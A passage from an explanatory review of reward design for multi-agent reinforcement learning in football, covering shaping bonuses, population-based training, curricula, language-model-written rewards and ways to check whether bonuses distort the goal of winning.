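The agents train on a weighted sum of four rewards: +1 for a goal scored, −1 for a goal conceded, one for a player's speed towards the ball, and one for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal. Only the player closest to the ball on each team can earn the reward for running towards it, so the teammate has less reason to crowd in. Each reward has its own discount factor.

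The researchers set these numbers by population-based training, which works as follows:

1. Sixteen agents start with different random weights and discount factors. They play one another, and each learns from its own training reward.
2. The program records wins, draws and defeats for every pair of agents, giving older results less weight.
3. At intervals, it replaces the lowest-ranked agent with a copy of another agent. The copy gets a mixture of the two agents' weights and discount factors, with some random changes.

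Collecting bonuses doesn't improve an agent's rank, so a bonus weight that makes agents lose matches should gradually disappear from the population. The ranking uses Nash averaging, which finds a mixture of agents that no single agent can beat on average and scores each agent by its results against that mixture. This prevents an agent from rising in rank just by beating many near-identical opponents.

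Drills in following a target, dribbling, shooting and kicking to a target also helped train the humanoids. In the full game, training penalised them for moving too differently from agents that had mastered the drills. The researchers trained three populations of agents with each of four versions of the method and tested them against 13 opponents that took no part in training.

| Version | Result |
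|---|---|
| Drills and the two speed bonuses | Best |
| Drills and goals only | Very poor: players scored but moved slowly and couldn't get up after falling |
| Speed bonuses without drills | Poor: two populations rolled along the ground, and one fell on the ball and hit it with its hands |
| Drills, speed bonuses and two teamwork bonuses | Good, but worse than without the teamwork bonuses |

The teamwork bonuses rewarded kicking the ball towards a teammate and spreading out across the pitch. With them, the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly on average, although most other measures of play hardly changed. In principle, population-based training should have reduced the weights of these bonuses until they did no harm. The researchers suggest that 16 agents may have been too few to tune the larger set of hyperparameters.

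Noise in the match results may also have contributed. Distinguishing a true win rate of 52% from one of 50% takes about 2,500 matches, so a bonus that slightly lowers the win rate can easily survive selection.

The experiment shows that more bonuses can make a team worse, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of tuning, because all four versions used population-based training. The bonuses also still mattered after tuning. In one passage of play that the researchers analysed, the reward for running towards the ball made up most of the player's estimate of future reward, and the share from scoring rose only around the shot.

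Checking behavior too early in training can also mislead. During roughly the first day of training, both teammates increasingly chased the ball. After several weeks, when one player was near the ball, the other stayed away more than 85% of the time. Someone who watched only the early matches might have blamed the bonus for crowding that went away with more training.

### Starting with easier tasks

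A curriculum is a series of tasks that get harder as the agent improves. It can make goals frequent enough for the agent to learn from them without a bonus. The practice scenarios in Google's simulator form a ready-made curriculum, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025).

One five-a-side project in the simulator used only the goal reward and trained its agents with a curriculum. Without the curriculum, the agents couldn't beat opponents that played at random. The first task placed four attackers next to the goal with only one defender nearby. Later tasks added defenders, moved the players further from goal and placed the ball at random, so the team had to win it first. Each practice game lasted at most 40 seconds and ended early if a team scored, possession changed or the ball went out.

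When every game began from the same positions, the agents learned to play only from those positions, so the designers randomised them. The agents also got stuck when the ball first appeared in random places, until the designers added easier versions of that task. After about two billion steps, the agents beat both the easy and the hard bot by roughly 13 goals in full-length matches.

Agents can learn strong five-a-side play from goals alone, but the curriculum that showed this took 2 billion training steps. Song and colleagues trained five-a-side teams with the checkpoint reward for 100 million steps, a twentieth as many, and their policy-adjusting algorithms won at least 95% of matches. The comparison is limited because the two projects used different set-ups and the curriculum's designers thought a shorter version would work.

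Schraner compared several curricula for full matches against the hard bot. The table gives the best average return from each type over 100 matches.

| Training | Average return |
|---|---|
| PPO without a curriculum | −1.40 |
| Full matches against the easy, medium and hard bots | −2.08 |
| Practice scenarios and full matches | −0.85 |
| Full matches, with a stronger bot after every 100 rounds of training | −0.48 |
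| Full matches, with a slightly stronger bot whenever the average return passed 0.9 | 1.00 |

The best curriculum raised the bot's difficulty setting, which runs from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.001. Schraner attributes the weaker results with practice scenarios to sudden changes in the starting positions and in what the agent observes. The version that began with full matches against the easy bot was probably too hard for an untrained agent.

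These returns are probably goal differences, because Schraner's reference result of −1.39 matches the goal difference that Kurach and colleagues reported for PPO trained on goals alone. If the returns included checkpoint bonuses, the 1.00 could come from goalless draws.

Lin and colleagues combined a curriculum with bonuses to train TiZero. The curriculum has ten levels, starting with players close to the goal and weak opponents, and TiZero moves up when its results are good enough. Its opponent at each level is a copy of itself from the level before. At the top level, it first plays mostly against its newest copies, then against the whole pool of past versions, more often facing those it struggles to beat. An opponent it beats half the time appears 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

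By the end of the curriculum, TiZero was still slightly weaker than the hard bot. After further training against past versions of itself, it won 85% of its matches in a comparison with other systems, with an average goal difference of 2.27. Lin and colleagues kept the bonuses after the curriculum, so TiZero isn't evidence that a curriculum can replace them.

Agents can also learn bad habits from a curriculum that has no bonuses. In a practice attack that ends when the team loses the ball, losing it has no penalty, so a shot with a 2% chance of scoring is better than keeping the ball until time runs out. In a full match, if the opponents score from 3% of the balls they win this way, the same shot lowers the team's expected goal difference by about 0.01. Agents therefore need enough training in full matches to learn how harmful losing the ball is.

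### Language models and other recent designs

Language models can write a reward function from a description of the task and the simulator's code. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes Eureka, a system in which the model writes several reward programs, then revises them based on how agents trained on them perform and on statistics for each part of the reward. This automates the trial and error that designers usually do by hand.

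*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* argues that the main weakness is that the language model has to infer which incentive caused a failure. If a football team stops shooting, for example, the cause could be a passing bonus, a penalty for losing the ball or too little training. The paper addresses this by giving the model direct measurements of which actions the reward favours and how it divides credit among teammates.

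*M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pauses training up to five times to show a person videos of the agents. A language model turns the person's comments into new reward terms, using templates for distance, actions and situations. If the person says that one player should fetch an object, the model can add a penalty proportional to that player's distance from the object. The weights of the added terms decay or change according to performance, so a bad suggestion needn't do lasting damage.

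Most of their tests used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, but they also ran a five-a-side football test and measured win rate, goal difference, shots and interceptions. These figures would help reveal a team that kept the ball without attacking. They might not reveal a team that replaced good shots with poor ones, though a person watching the videos might notice.

A template that penalises distance from the ball could make every player chase it, as Song and colleagues' pressing term did. In Wang and colleagues' method, the person can catch this at the next pause, but only if they recognise it as a problem.

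Recent robot football systems still rely heavily on hand-written bonuses. *Reinforcement Learning Enabled Adaptive Multi-Task Control for Bipedal Soccer Robots* (2026) rewards its robots for forward speed and closeness to the goal, among other things. The closeness reward depends on the robot's position, not the ball's, so a robot could collect it at every step by standing near the goal. Counting how often the robots wait there without the ball would test for this.

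*Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* includes a safeguard against standing still, the problem Haarnoja and colleagues ran into. A robot loses 100 points of reward if it hardly moves for a second and 1,000 if it falls. Ignoring the other rewards, trying to move is worthwhile only if the robot falls less than about once every ten seconds. A robot early in training may fall more often than that, so this penalty might not get it moving without easier practice first.

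*Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) uses bonuses to train kicking as a separate skill for four-legged robots. The robot earns reward for walking behind the ball, facing the right way and kicking. After a good enough kick, it is rewarded for standing steadily instead. Training skills separately keeps these bonuses from influencing decisions about when to shoot or pass, though a weakness in the kick can still limit the whole team.

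### Checks for any method

Designers should record goals separately from bonuses throughout training, including in practice scenarios. For example, *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* makes a scenario harder by moving two of the five chasing defenders in front of the goal. The average reward alone wouldn't show how many goals this change prevented.

Detecting small effects takes many matches. TiZero's goal difference had a standard deviation of 1.93 goals per match. If two teams' results vary that much, each has to play about 3,000 matches to reveal a gap of 0.1 goals between their average goal differences. The opponents should include some that the agents never met in training, as in the humanoid experiments, because a team can become very good at beating one familiar opponent.

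Watching matches can reveal problems that the score doesn't show. Song and colleagues built a viewer that steps through a match one moment at a time, because key moments were hard to find in ordinary replays. They also wrote a program that divides each match at goals and changes of possession, then counts passes, interceptions and assists. Designers could use the same divisions to check how often a team reaches a good shooting position and doesn't shoot, and whether it keeps attacking when it is behind. If agents trained with the bonus passed up these shots more often than agents trained without it, that would be a warning sign that the bonus is distorting the objective.

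The most direct check is to retrain the agents without each bonus in turn. With four bonuses and five random seeds per version, this takes 25 training runs, including those with all four bonuses. Song and colleagues report 12 hours for an eleven-a-side run, so 25 runs would take about 12 days on one server. TiZero also has four bonuses but trained for 45 days, so even one run of each version would take 225 days in sequence. Large projects may have to run this check with smaller teams or shorter training, where a bonus may have a different effect.
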